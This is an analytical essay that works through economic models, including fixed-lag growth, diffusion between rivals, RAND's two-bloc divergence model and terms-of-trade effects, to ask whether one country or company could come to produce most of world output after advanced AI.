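At Hanson's growth rate of 45% a year, far faster than any large economy has grown, a country would need a head start of more than twelve years to produce 100 times as much as the country behind it.

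These figures assume that the two economies are equally large when they reach the same stage. For the United States against the rest of the world, we have to start from the present odds (US output divided by the rest of the world's) and multiply them by the extra growth during the lag, meaning growth beyond the ordinary rate that both sides had before. At market exchange rates, the odds must rise 2.9-fold for the United States to reach half of world output and 289-fold to reach 99%. With a six-month lag, the extra growth would have to double output about every four months to reach half and every 22 days to reach 99%. With a ten-year lag, it would have to double output every six and a half years to reach half and every 15 months to reach 99% (own calculations). This treats all other countries as one follower with a single lag. One large country close behind the leader could keep it well below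 99%, however far behind the others were.

A lead of this kind disappears if the leader's growth stops and the follower goes on to reach the same level. Suppose the leader's output doubles every year for ten years, from 1 to 1,024, and then stays there. A follower two years behind has an output of 256 when the leader stops, 512 a year later and 1,024 the year after that. The ratio of their outputs falls from 4 to 2 to 1. To keep its lead, the leader would have to keep growing or use its temporary advantage to secure something the follower could not get later, which is why Davidson thinks resources in space could matter so much.

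### A ten-year lag for poorer countries

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applies the fixed-lag idea to poor countries. It compares rich and poor economies to two cyclists riding 30 seconds apart. When the leader reaches a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows, even though they remain 30 seconds apart.

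*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models automation in leading and poorer economies. In the model, firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Machine costs fall by a constant percentage each year, so machines take over harder tasks over time. In the leading economies, the automated share of tasks follows an S-shaped curve over 15 years, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. Annual growth rises from 2% to 18%, Korinek and Suh's figure for full automation. Poorer countries get the same boost to growth ten years later.

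The natural logarithm of the income gap equals the total boost to growth that a country without the lag would have received over the last ten years. By year 25, that boost is 16 percentage points a year for ten years, which adds up to 1.6. The gap is therefore e^1.6, or 4.95, so incomes in poorer countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the lag. This is in addition to the present gap between rich and poor, because it compares two possible futures for the same countries. The fivefold gap persists if growth remains at 18% everywhere, and closes if the boost fades.

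If the United States followed this path and every other country followed it ten years later, the US share of world output at market exchange rates would rise from 25.5% to 63%. With a two-year lag, it would reach only 32%. It would reach half with a lag of 6.7 years and 99% with a lag of 35 years (own calculations). Fast but steady growth could therefore give a leader a majority of world output if the others were far enough behind, but a 99% share would need an implausibly long lag.

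Latham-Proença based the ten years on estimates by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied the spread of 25 technologies across 139 countries. The internet and personal computers each reached slow adopters about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. Even after a technology arrives, non-Western countries on average use it only 47% as intensively as Western ones, and this gap has been widening. Latham-Proença added a few years to account for this gap, and also gives significant weight to lags of 15 or 20 years.

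The model also gives a formula for the lag:

D = h × log₂(cost disadvantage)

Here h is the time machine costs take to halve, and the cost disadvantage is the ratio of machine costs to labour costs in the poorer country divided by the same ratio in the richer one. If costs halve every three years and the disadvantage is tenfold, the lag is again about ten years. Coefficient Giving illustrates the disadvantage with a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000 a year, using the robot would save $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, using the robot would add $48,000 a year to costs. Poor countries also have higher interest rates and less reliable electricity.

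Most of these reasons don't apply to Germany or Japan, where wages are high and factories already use many robots. Latham-Proença also counts China among the leading economies. So the ten-year figure is evidence about how far Malawi might trail the United States, but it is little evidence about how far behind the rivals that matter most to a country trying to produce most of the world's output would be.

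The formula also implies that faster progress in machines shortens the lag as well as the transition, which counts against the idea of one country racing ahead. If costs halved every year and a half instead of every three years, the lag would be five years, and with the same final growth rate the gap would be 2.2-fold instead of fivefold (own calculation). Latham-Proença therefore considers it a strained assumption to combine a fast transition with a long lag.

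Some followers might never complete the path. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the Coefficient Giving post, objected that this has been the usual outcome in the past, and that much of the world still lacks full access to electricity and effective use of computers. The post's opening example supports him. Mali's output per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Latham-Proença accepts that assuming followers will complete the path is probably too optimistic, but points out that the gap would be larger without that assumption. In the model, a country that automated only 75% of the remaining tasks would end up growing at 12.1% instead of 18%. The leader would then double its lead about every twelve years for as long as both rates lasted (own calculation).

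### Does copying speed up along with invention?

A fixed lag is only an assumption, and followers can shorten it by copying. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued since *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that copying would not keep up. He considered a future like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and expected leaks and spying to be only slightly faster than now because they would still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union, for example, had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build its first atomic bomb.

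The size of the lead depends heavily on whether copying speeds up along with growth. Suppose a follower takes three years to copy the leader and both economies grow at 3% a year. The leader is then about 9% ahead. If growth becomes 100 times as fast, output multiplies about 20-fold each year, and the same three-year delay makes the leader about 8,100 times as large as the follower. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the leader is about 2.5 times as large. If copying becomes 100 times as fast, taking 11 days, the leader is again about 9% ahead (own calculations).

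Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that his 2019 argument had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, while the distance between them, which stands for the lead in ideas, grows. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, its lead grows slightly in ideas and shrinks a great deal in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He concluded that when many projects share in the progress, a strong automatic force works against any one of them pulling ahead.

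This correction limits what we can conclude from the fixed-lag rule. If general progress speeds up tenfold and the leader's stock of secret ideas stays the same, the lag falls to a tenth of its length. The leader then grows no more during the lag than it did before, so its lead in output is no larger. Faster general progress widens that lead only if the leader makes much of the progress itself and keeps it secret.

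Kokotajlo still thought that Davidson's essay overestimated diffusion. If China's economy progressed at 100 times the normal speed, he argued, American engineers would need about as long as they do now to take apart a new Chinese product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems rather than people would hold the important secrets. Davidson replied that if AI made designing a new technology 100 times as fast, it should speed up copying at least as much, because a copier starts with clues.

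Davidson and Kokotajlo had made different assumptions about the countries behind the leader. Davidson assumed that they would have powerful AI too, either their own or bought from the leader. Kokotajlo assumed that the leader alone had superintelligence, or at least that everyone else's AI was much worse. Using *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, he estimated that a project six months ahead could have AI that sped up research about 100 times as much as its rival's did. Davidson agreed that such a lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. A German company using Chinese AI that was six months behind could plausibly be too slow to copy American products.

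Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what happens afterwards. Davidson expects a software intelligence explosion to stall, after which the followers' AI would become about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots then took years to multiply, the followers could still catch up. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial phases to overlap, so the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity by then. He also thinks a leader with superintelligence would find ways to slow its rivals down. In his view, even Israel might outgrow the world from a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it, although he conceded that a United States with more than ten times Israel's computing power would catch up quickly.

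It also matters whether the company selling the AI makes the new products itself. Davidson pointed out that a single American company that invented both would have good reason to stop foreign customers from using its AI to copy its products. A company that only sold access to AI would have no such reason, because a German firm copying American robots would be a paying customer. In that case the American government would have to step in to protect the lead.

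Both positions are consistent, and which one applies depends mainly on whether followers can use AI nearly as capable as the leader's. Today they can, since companies sell their best public models abroad and other countries' models trail by months. Kokotajlo's case requires that they no longer can by the time the fastest growth begins.

### Research and diffusion as separate channels

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formal model of a follower that does its own research and also learns from the leader. The paper is about AI capability instead of GDP, and mainly asks how long an agreement between rivals to pause AI development could last. In a simplified version, the follower's capability rises at the rate

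a + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

where a is the speed of its own research and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap a month, and 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its lag, because there would be less and less left to copy.

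The equation also helps to explain the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson. If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap settles where the follower moves at the same speed, at (v − a)/δ. Dividing by v turns this into a lag in time:

lag = (1 − a/v) / δ

When the leader advances much faster than the follower's own research, a/v is close to zero and the lag approaches 1/δ. With Gan's diffusion rate, that limit is 9.4 months, however fast the leader goes. This is the case Kokotajlo describes, in which diffusion keeps its old pace and a roughly constant lag gives the leader a growing advantage. If AI also made diffusion ten times as fast, as Davidson suggests it might, the limit would fall to under a month (own calculations).

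Secrecy helps a leader more if it keeps advancing. According to Gan, halving diffusion would lengthen the time needed to catch a stopped leader from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader kept advancing quickly, it would double the limit on the follower's lag, to almost 19 months (own calculation). More computing power also helps a follower catch up faster. If both countries paused but kept adding chips, a follower that secretly resumed after two years would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, even though the gap in capability had not changed.

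Gan's numbers are illustrative. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the share of progress due to diffusion is calculated from them. In the simplified model, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%. Empirical evidence on how much followers learn from leaders could change the result considerably.

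### Could a single company do it?

An appendix to the Forethought essay applies the race against time to one company. The company would first automate AI research and use its lead to monopolise the best AI, perhaps by buying up most of the world's AI chips or lobbying for favourable rules. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour but would still need factories, machines and robots. Before rivals caught up, it would have to own more physical capital than everyone else combined.

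Davidson puts the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, which is four times annual world output of roughly $100 trillion. He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. If that capital doubled every month, it would grow to

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

The result depends almost entirely on the monthly doublings. Davidson expects about one doubling a year soon after AGI. At that pace, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need 8.6 years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world economy did not grow (own calculations). He therefore bet against this scenario, though he called the idea surprisingly plausible.

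He later decided that rivals would take longer to start catching up than he had assumed. He had originally argued that once rivals also had AGI, their larger stock of capital would let them build more, learn more from building and so improve faster than the company. But when rivals first reach AGI, the company's AI could already be far better than theirs, and the company would keep its advantage in thinking until its software intelligence explosion ran out and the others caught up. By then it would have had longer to experiment with robots, and its much smarter AI might have learned more from each one it built. The company would also build its machines over many generations, while the rest of the world would build a similar number at once and have fewer chances to improve the design.

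After this revision, the scenarios Davidson found most plausible involved a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital and robots whose number doubles in about a month at first and then faster. Without the speed-up, six monthly doublings would turn $250 billion into $16 trillion, only 4% of the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. To reach $400 trillion in six months, the capital would have to double every 17 days on average (own calculations). Davidson still thought the company would probably fail, but he rated its chances higher than he had at first.

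Kokotajlo was more optimistic about the company's chances. He suggested that it could sell software, drugs and entertainment to the rest of the world and spend the income on materials and labour for its robot factories. Davidson answered that suppliers of hard-to-replace machines, such as the Dutch chip-printing equipment maker ASML, could demand a large part of the gains. If the company's lead were only six months, they could also refuse to sell to it and wait for its closest rival to catch up.

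## RAND's 2026 model of a leading and a following bloc

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether followers can copy as fast as a leader advances. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a similar question with equations for two blocs, a leader and a follower. Sytsma says the leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback in the economy widens its lead faster than the follower's copying and investment can close it.

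The term describes which way a gap is moving, so a bloc can have a decisive economic advantage while only slightly richer than its rival. Sytsma does not claim that such a bloc could force others to obey it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, similarly argues that building AGI first would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power at an acceptable cost.

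### The gaps and how they feed each other

Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work a person can. A bloc's output per person then depends on its capital, its technology (how productive each worker is, human or artificial) and its deployment of AI (how much artificial labour it uses). He measures each gap as the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means equality, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.61 means 100 times as much. The gap in income per head is

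Δy = α × Δk + (1 − α) × (Δx + Δz)

where Δk, Δx and Δz are the gaps in capital, technology and deployment, and α is capital's weight in production, which he sets at 0.3. A fourth gap, Δh, is in the hardware that runs AI, such as chips, data centres and their power supply. Three equations give the yearly changes in technology, deployment and hardware:

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

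change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, if positive)

change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary extra growth in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | How fast the technology gap widens (above 0) or closes (below 0) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
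| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A λx of −0.14, for example, would halve the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, as in a software intelligence explosion.

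Sytsma considers two speeds of investment. When capital adjusts fast, it flows to the more productive bloc at once, so the capital gap Δk and the income gap both equal Δx + Δz. When it adjusts slowly, the capital gap moves only 7 to 12% of the way toward the income gap each year, so at first only 70% of a new lead in technology and deployment shows up in income. Hardware can also be plentiful or scarce, which gives four cases.

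### A gap that widens without self-improving AI

In the simplest case, capital adjusts fast, hardware is plentiful and the leader's temporary advantages have ended. Two equations remain:

change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × Δz

change in Δz = ρ × Δx + λz × Δz

In the long run both gaps grow or shrink at the same rate, g. The change in each gap is then g times its size, so (g − λx) × Δx = β × Δz and (g − λz) × Δz = ρ × Δx. Multiplying the two equations and cancelling the gaps gives

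(g − λx)(g − λz) = βρ

If both λs are negative, g is exactly zero when βρ = λxλz. Stronger feedback makes g positive, so the gaps widen if

βρ > λxλz

Suppose both gaps would close at 20% a year on their own (λx = λz = −0.2) and β and ρ are both 0.25. Then βρ is 0.0625 and λxλz is 0.04, so the condition holds. The equation becomes (g + 0.2)² = 0.0625, which gives g = 0.05. If β and ρ were both 0.15, g would be −0.05 and the gaps would close.

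Companies and workers who use AI generate data and experience that improve it, and better AI gets used more. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. Because of it, the leader can pull away even if the follower steadily copies its technology and AI doesn't speed up AI research.

Because the gaps are logarithms, a 5% rate makes the ratio of incomes grow faster and faster. A leader twice as rich as the follower would be four times as rich after 14 years and sixteen times as rich after 28. Its growth lead would rise from 3.5 percentage points a year to 23 when it was 100 times as rich (own calculations). Countries in the historical record kept roughly steady growth leads or lost them as they grew.

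### When hardware runs short

The flywheel needs enough hardware to run the additional AI. In the example, the hardware gap would have to grow as fast as the deployment gap. If the hardware gap also closes at 20% a year by itself, this requires μ to be at least 0.125 (own calculation), which is above the top of Sytsma's range. The leader would run short of hardware, and only the AI it could actually run would improve its technology. With fast capital, the equations become

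change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × Δh

change in Δh = μ × (Δx + Δh) + λh × Δh

The same method gives a new condition for the gaps to widen when λx is negative:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In this loop, higher income pays for more hardware, more hardware runs more AI, and using more AI improves technology and raises income again. With μ at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, βμ is 0.025 and the right-hand side is 0.02. The gaps still widen, but by 1.6% a year instead of 5%. If μ were below about 0.089, the gaps would close (own calculations).

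A hardware shortage therefore slows the leader down, but it can also protect its lead, because the richer bloc can afford to expand faster. Slow capital delays the income gap without changing whether it widens:

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Gaps widen if βρ > λxλz | Gaps widen if βμ > λx(λh + μ) |
| Slow capital | Same condition, but income diverges later | Same condition, but income diverges later |

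Sytsma's conditions for slow capital and scarce hardware are more complicated, but they reduce to the condition in the table for the ranges he uses, with λx below zero (own calculation).

### 4,000 simulated futures

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. He based the range for λz on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% of users, and the range for λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ runs from roughly today's spending on AI infrastructure to a wartime-scale mobilisation of 10% of GDP. He found no evidence for β and ρ, so he used the full range from 0 to 1.

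In each run, the leader gets extra growth for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which the advantage fades. This is different from a lag of the same length. With average values and fast capital, two years of extra growth would make the leader about 7.4 times as rich per head as the follower even without any feedback, and six months would make it about 1.6 times as rich (own calculations). The runs with the longest head starts therefore build in much of the dominance that the model is supposed to explain.

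The gaps closed in about 21% of the runs. In about half, the leader's income per head reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That requires an average growth lead of 23 percentage points a year, between four and five times the lead China has sustained since 2000. In the remaining 28%, the gap was on course to widen but stayed below 100-fold. These runs count as decisive economic advantages, although Sytsma notes that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

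A longer head start barely changed how often the gaps closed, but it made extreme outcomes more common. With fast capital, the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one.

Technology was self-reinforcing, with λx above zero, in 96% of the runs that reached 100-fold. These runs took about ten years on average to get there, and the other 82 took longer. The hardware loop accounted for 80 of those 82, and the flywheel for two. About 86% of draws with a negative λx should meet the flywheel condition, βρ > λxλz (own calculation), but hardware usually runs short before the flywheel has taken the leader very far.

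### How much depends on the range for λx

Sytsma drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was above zero in about 62.5% of the draws. Within his ranges, a positive λx always widens the gaps. The table combines his results with the expected number of draws on each side of zero (own calculation).

| Outcome after 20 years | λx above 0 (about 2,500 runs) | λx below 0 (about 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
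| Gaps close | 0% | 56% |
| Gaps widen, but stay below 100-fold | 22% | 38% |
| Income gap reaches 100-fold | 78% | 5% |

Half of all runs thus end in a 100-fold gap largely because of how often the sampled range allowed self-reinforcing technology. If only one draw in ten had a positive λx and the rates in the table stayed the same, about 13% of runs would reach 100-fold. Sytsma says the simulations explore possibilities and are not forecasts, so the percentages don't estimate how likely each outcome is.

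The top of the range for λx, 0.5, also has a weak basis. Sytsma starts from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. He takes a fourfold speed-up and assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of its gain after others copy it. On these assumptions, the leader's technology grows faster by about 0.53 a year, which he rounds to 0.5.

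But λx multiplies the existing gap, while the estimate is a steady growth lead. The two give the same growth lead only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If the leader's technology is 10% better, a λx of 0.5 adds about 5 percentage points a year to its growth lead, and if it is 100 times better, 230 points (own calculations). The estimate supports a large φ for as long as the software advantage lasts, but it is not evidence that a wider gap makes the leader's technology advance faster.

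Recent evidence on AI models mostly points to a negative λx. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied ratings from LM Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the models ranked 10th, 20th and 50th shrank by 53%, 61% and 66%. These declines correspond to a λx of about −0.35 to −0.5, below the lowest value Sytsma considered (own calculation). Developers also improved more in the categories where they were further behind. Each additional 10 points behind the leader was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in later releases.

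Chatbot ratings are a poor measure of a whole economy's technology, though, and the models that trail the leader often come from the same country. A gap can also shrink because the test stops distinguishing good models from very good ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes an argument of this kind, in which the leading model nears a test's maximum score first and models trained with far less computing power eventually do too.

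The evidence for convergence between countries is weaker. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. With a fixed lag, the gap in quality widens if progress speeds up. All of this evidence comes from a period when people still did most AI research, so λx could become positive later. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes that more plausible.

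### Whether a follower could stop the divergence

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich per head, by changing the parameters from that point on in the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap. The first policy package, full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions that make it harder for the leader to build more hardware. The second, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

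| Strong version of each package | 100-fold gap prevented, λx above 0 | 100-fold gap prevented, λx below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial worked better when it started earlier. When technology was self-reinforcing, strong denial that began while the income gap was still small prevented a 100-fold gap in about a quarter of runs. In the rest, it delayed that gap by little more than a year.

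The two columns differ partly because the assumed intervention is small. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.5 in the simulations, so the feedback stays positive in most runs with self-reinforcing technology. A package that cut λx by 0.3 would presumably be much more effective. The column for λx below zero is also based on only about 80 runs.

The model also does not show how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per head would impose such controls. The follower would need to control something the leader could not easily replace, such as chip-making equipment, and absorb the losses from withholding it.

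### Catch-up at large gaps, and trade

In the model, a follower closes the same percentage of the gap each year whether the leader is 10% ahead or 100 times ahead. Catch-up could well get stronger as the gap widens, since there is more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges this and expects the gap would then settle at a very large but finite size.

The income gap might stop growing while it is still fairly small. In the flywheel example, the gap grew by 5% a year. Suppose that catch-up speeds up by 2 percentage points each time the leader's relative income multiplies by 2.7. The gap then stops growing when the leader is about 12 times as rich as the follower. If catch-up speeds up by more than about 1.1 points each time, the leader never becomes 100 times as rich (own calculations). The results of Raman and colleagues suggest that developers improve more when they are further behind, though their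 ratings don't cover anything close to a 100-fold gap in income.

The two blocs also do not trade in the model. The λs account for the spread of technology, but the follower cannot buy the leader's robots, sell it materials or gain from lower prices. Sytsma thinks trade could either widen or narrow the gaps. If the leader sold AI-intensive products abroad, for instance, the follower would gain income but might have less reason to build its own industry.

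Sytsma's main result depends less on his assumption that AI can replace people in every task. In an appendix, he models people and AI as imperfect substitutes. The gaps can still widen in that version, but the feedback through deployment is weaker as long as human work remains important.

### From income per head to a share of output

A 100-fold gap in income per head is not the same as a 100-fold gap in output. If the leader has a fraction p of the two blocs' combined population and R times the follower's income per head, its share of their combined output is

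R × p / (R × p + 1 − p)

The table applies this with R at 100 and present populations (own calculations).

| Leader and follower | Leader's share of the population | Leader's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocs of equal size | 50% | 99.0% |
| China, with the United States as follower | 80.3% | 99.8% |
| United States, with China as follower | 19.7% | 96.1% |
| China, with all other countries as follower | 17.5% | 95.5% |
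| United States, with all other countries as follower | 4.3% | 81.8% |
| A country with 1% of the world's people, with all others as follower | 1% | 50.3% |

Even Sytsma's extreme outcome would leave the United States well short of 99% of world output. When he explains why he chose 100-fold as a threshold, he treats a gap in output per person as if it were a gap in total output. He writes that a leader spending 10% of its output on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output each year. This is true if the two blocs have equal populations, but for the United States and China the figure would be about 2.5 times (own calculation).

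Population also doesn't affect how the gaps develop in Sytsma's model, so a small, rich country is as likely to pull away as a continent with the same income per head. In Davidson's model, a larger economy grows faster. Ignoring population seems wrong for chip factories and large training runs, because their cost depends on their scale, not on how many people live in the country paying for them.

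### A simulation of China and the United States

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, compared two actual countries, the United States and China, and reached a different conclusion about who would gain. They used five production functions, ranging from people working alone to people working alongside AI agents (AI systems that work on their own) that become more productive as their number grows. When AI only assists people, the United States keeps its lead and output in both countries levels off. When AI agents produce independently, China's output rises more steeply, and they conclude that China could narrow the gap and perhaps overtake the United States.

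This follows mainly from the assumed number of agents. China starts with about 150 million and adds 5 million a year, and the United States starts with 44.5 million and adds 1.5 million. Because each country adds the same number every year, growth in the number of agents slows from 3.3% a year to 2.0% after 20 years (own calculation). The total stock of capital is fixed, and neither country uses its extra output to build more agents. A country's lead therefore cannot speed up its growth, and the simulation cannot show whether one country would outgrow the other in the way Sytsma or Davidson describes.

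The estimate of the agents' productivity is also hard to accept. Qian and Liu calculate what people and capital would have produced in 2019 at 2010 efficiency, and credit AI with the rest of that year's output. By this method, AI accounted for about 40% of China's output and 30% of America's in 2019 (own calculation from their figures), three years before the release of ChatGPT.

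## A fast-growing country that trades: prices and gains to partners

Sytsma's two blocs do not trade, and Davidson's calculations leave out prices. But a country that sells much more of something usually has to accept a lower price for it. If the leader made ten times as many robots while everyone else kept producing the same amounts of beef, copper and holidays in Italy, each robot would trade for less beef. The leader's share of world output would then rise more slowly by value than by quantity.

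A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. When this ratio falls, part of the benefit of the country's growth goes to its foreign customers.

### From quantities to values

The size of the effect depends on how easily buyers can replace other goods with the leader's. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. If the leader's goods become 1% cheaper relative to other goods, buyers take about σ percent more of them relative to other goods. Let Q be the factor by which the leader's output has risen relative to everyone else's, and P the factor by which its relative price has changed. Then

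Q = P^(−σ), so P = Q^(−1/σ)

Multiplying price by quantity gives the change in relative value, which is also the change in the leader's odds:

P × Q = Q^(1−1/σ)

With σ = 3, an eightfold rise in relative quantity halves the price, so the leader's odds rise only fourfold.

If the leader's output grows g percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, its odds grow at (1 − 1/σ) × g. At σ = 3 this is two thirds of g, so reaching half of world output takes 1.5 times as long as it would if relative prices stayed fixed. At σ = 1 the price falls as fast as the quantity rises, so the leader's share stays constant, and below 1 its share falls.

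The table shows what happens if a leader with 25% of world output increases its production tenfold while other countries' production stays the same and all goods are traded freely. Real income means how much of the world's mix of goods a country can buy. The last column uses a steady growth gap of 10 percentage points (own calculations).

| σ | Price of the leader's goods | Leader's share by value | Leader's real income | Everyone else's real income | Years from 25% to half |
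|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Unchanged | 77% | 10 times | Unchanged | 11 |
| 10 | −21% | 73% | 8.9 times | +12% | 12 |
| 3 | −54% | 61% | 6.4 times | +38% | 16.5 |
| 2 | −68% | 51% | 4.9 times | +54% | 22 |
| 1 | −90% | 25% | 1.8 times | +78% | Never |
| 0.5 | −99% | 3% | 0.17 times | +66% | Never |

If σ is 3, the rest of the world gets 38% richer without producing more. But as long as σ is above 1, the price effect only delays the leader, and the delay can be long when the target is 99%. In Davidson's model with b at 1, a leader that starts 1.25 times as large as its rival must grow 392-fold to produce 99 times as much. For its output to be worth 99 times as much when σ is 3, it must grow about 3,500-fold (own calculation, with equal prices at the start).

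A country's measured share of world output depends on which prices statisticians use. Maddison's historical shares use 1990 prices for every year, so they follow quantities. At σ = 1, a leader could produce 99% of the world's output, measured at the old prices, and still earn only a quarter of the world's income. The income share is a better guide to what the leader could buy from others, but the quantity it produces seems more important for the weapons or robots it could build.

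### Why trade might keep countries growing together

Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, make the best-known argument that this effect keeps income gaps between countries from growing without limit. They wanted to explain why the spread of incomes between countries changed little between 1960 and 1990, even though some countries saved and invested much more than others. Their model leaves out the two usual explanations, that technology spreads between countries and that each extra machine in a country adds less than the one before. In its basic version, capital is the only input and doubling a country's capital doubles its output, so without trade a country that invested more would grow faster for ever.

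Trade changes this because each country makes its own set of products. A country that builds up capital faster than average makes more of each product, and its export prices fall. In the model the return on its capital is

return = φ × p^τ

where p is its terms of trade, τ is exports as a share of income, and φ measures how well its policies and institutions turn resources into new capital. As p falls, investment pays less and slows down. Meanwhile the country's demand for imports raises prices and returns elsewhere, so other countries invest more. In the long run, all countries grow at the same rate. Those that invest well are permanently richer, but they stop pulling away.

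This claim is stronger than the σ formula's. In the formula, the leader's output keeps growing faster and only its value lags behind, but in the model lower prices also slow the growth of the output itself.

But a stable distribution can still be very unequal. If two countries differ only in φ, the ratio of their incomes settles at

(φ₁/φ₂)^((σ−1)/τ)

With σ at 2.6 and τ at 0.3, the values Acemoglu and Ventura use, the exponent is 5.3. If automation permanently doubled φ in the leading country and nowhere else, that country's odds would end up 40 times as high, which would raise a 25% share of world output to 93% (own calculation). So even a model built to explain why countries grow together allows one country to produce most of the world's output, if its technical advantage lasts.

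The evidence for the price effect is fairly weak. Across countries, growth between 1965 and 1985 was unrelated to changes in the terms of trade. Acemoglu and Ventura argue that this is because countries grow for different reasons. Better products, for example, raise both output and export prices, which would hide the effect of producing more of the same goods. Acemoglu and Ventura therefore isolated the growth that came from building up capital. They used each country's income in 1965 to predict this part of its growth, because countries that start out poor for their levels of schooling and health tend to invest quickly.

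Among 79 countries, each additional percentage point of such growth went with a 0.6-point annual decline in the terms of trade, which implies a σ of about 2.6. At that value, a leader would take about 60% longer to reach half of world output. But the standard error was 0.27, so σ could be from about 1.9 to 14, and the delay from 8% to 110% (own calculations). Without the five oil exporters, the result was not significant at the 5% level. Acemoglu and Ventura advise caution because the sample is small and comparisons between countries are hard to interpret.

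The effect is also slow. With these values, a country closes about 1.1% of the distance to its long-run position each year, so it takes around 60 years to close half the distance. Actual economies converge at about 2% a year, which suggests that copying or diminishing returns also contribute. A country going through an AI boom could pull far ahead before falling prices slowed it much.

### Growth that harms the grower, and growth that harms its partners

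In an extreme case, which the economist Jagdish Bhagwati described in 1958 and called immiserizing growth, a country gets poorer by producing more. This happens in the last row of the table, where σ is 0.5. The leader produces ten times as much as before, but all of its output together buys only a sixth of what its original output bought.

Immiserizing growth requires σ to be lower than the share of income the country spends on imports (own calculation). That share starts at 75% in the table, which assumes that nobody favours home-made goods. It is closer to 30% in most rich countries, and lower still in the United States. Immiserizing growth is therefore a danger for a country that lives by exporting one crop, but it seems unlikely in a large economy that makes most of what it uses. Such an economy could also protect itself by taxing or limiting its exports to keep their price up.

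The partners do not always gain either. In a 2004 article on globalisation, the economist Paul Samuelson used a simple model of the United States and China, each able to make two goods. If China gets better at making the good it exports, Americans can buy it more cheaply and are better off. If China gets better at making the good that America exports, the American good loses value, and Americans can be permanently worse off. At worst, the two countries no longer have any reason to trade, and American income falls to what it would have been without trade.

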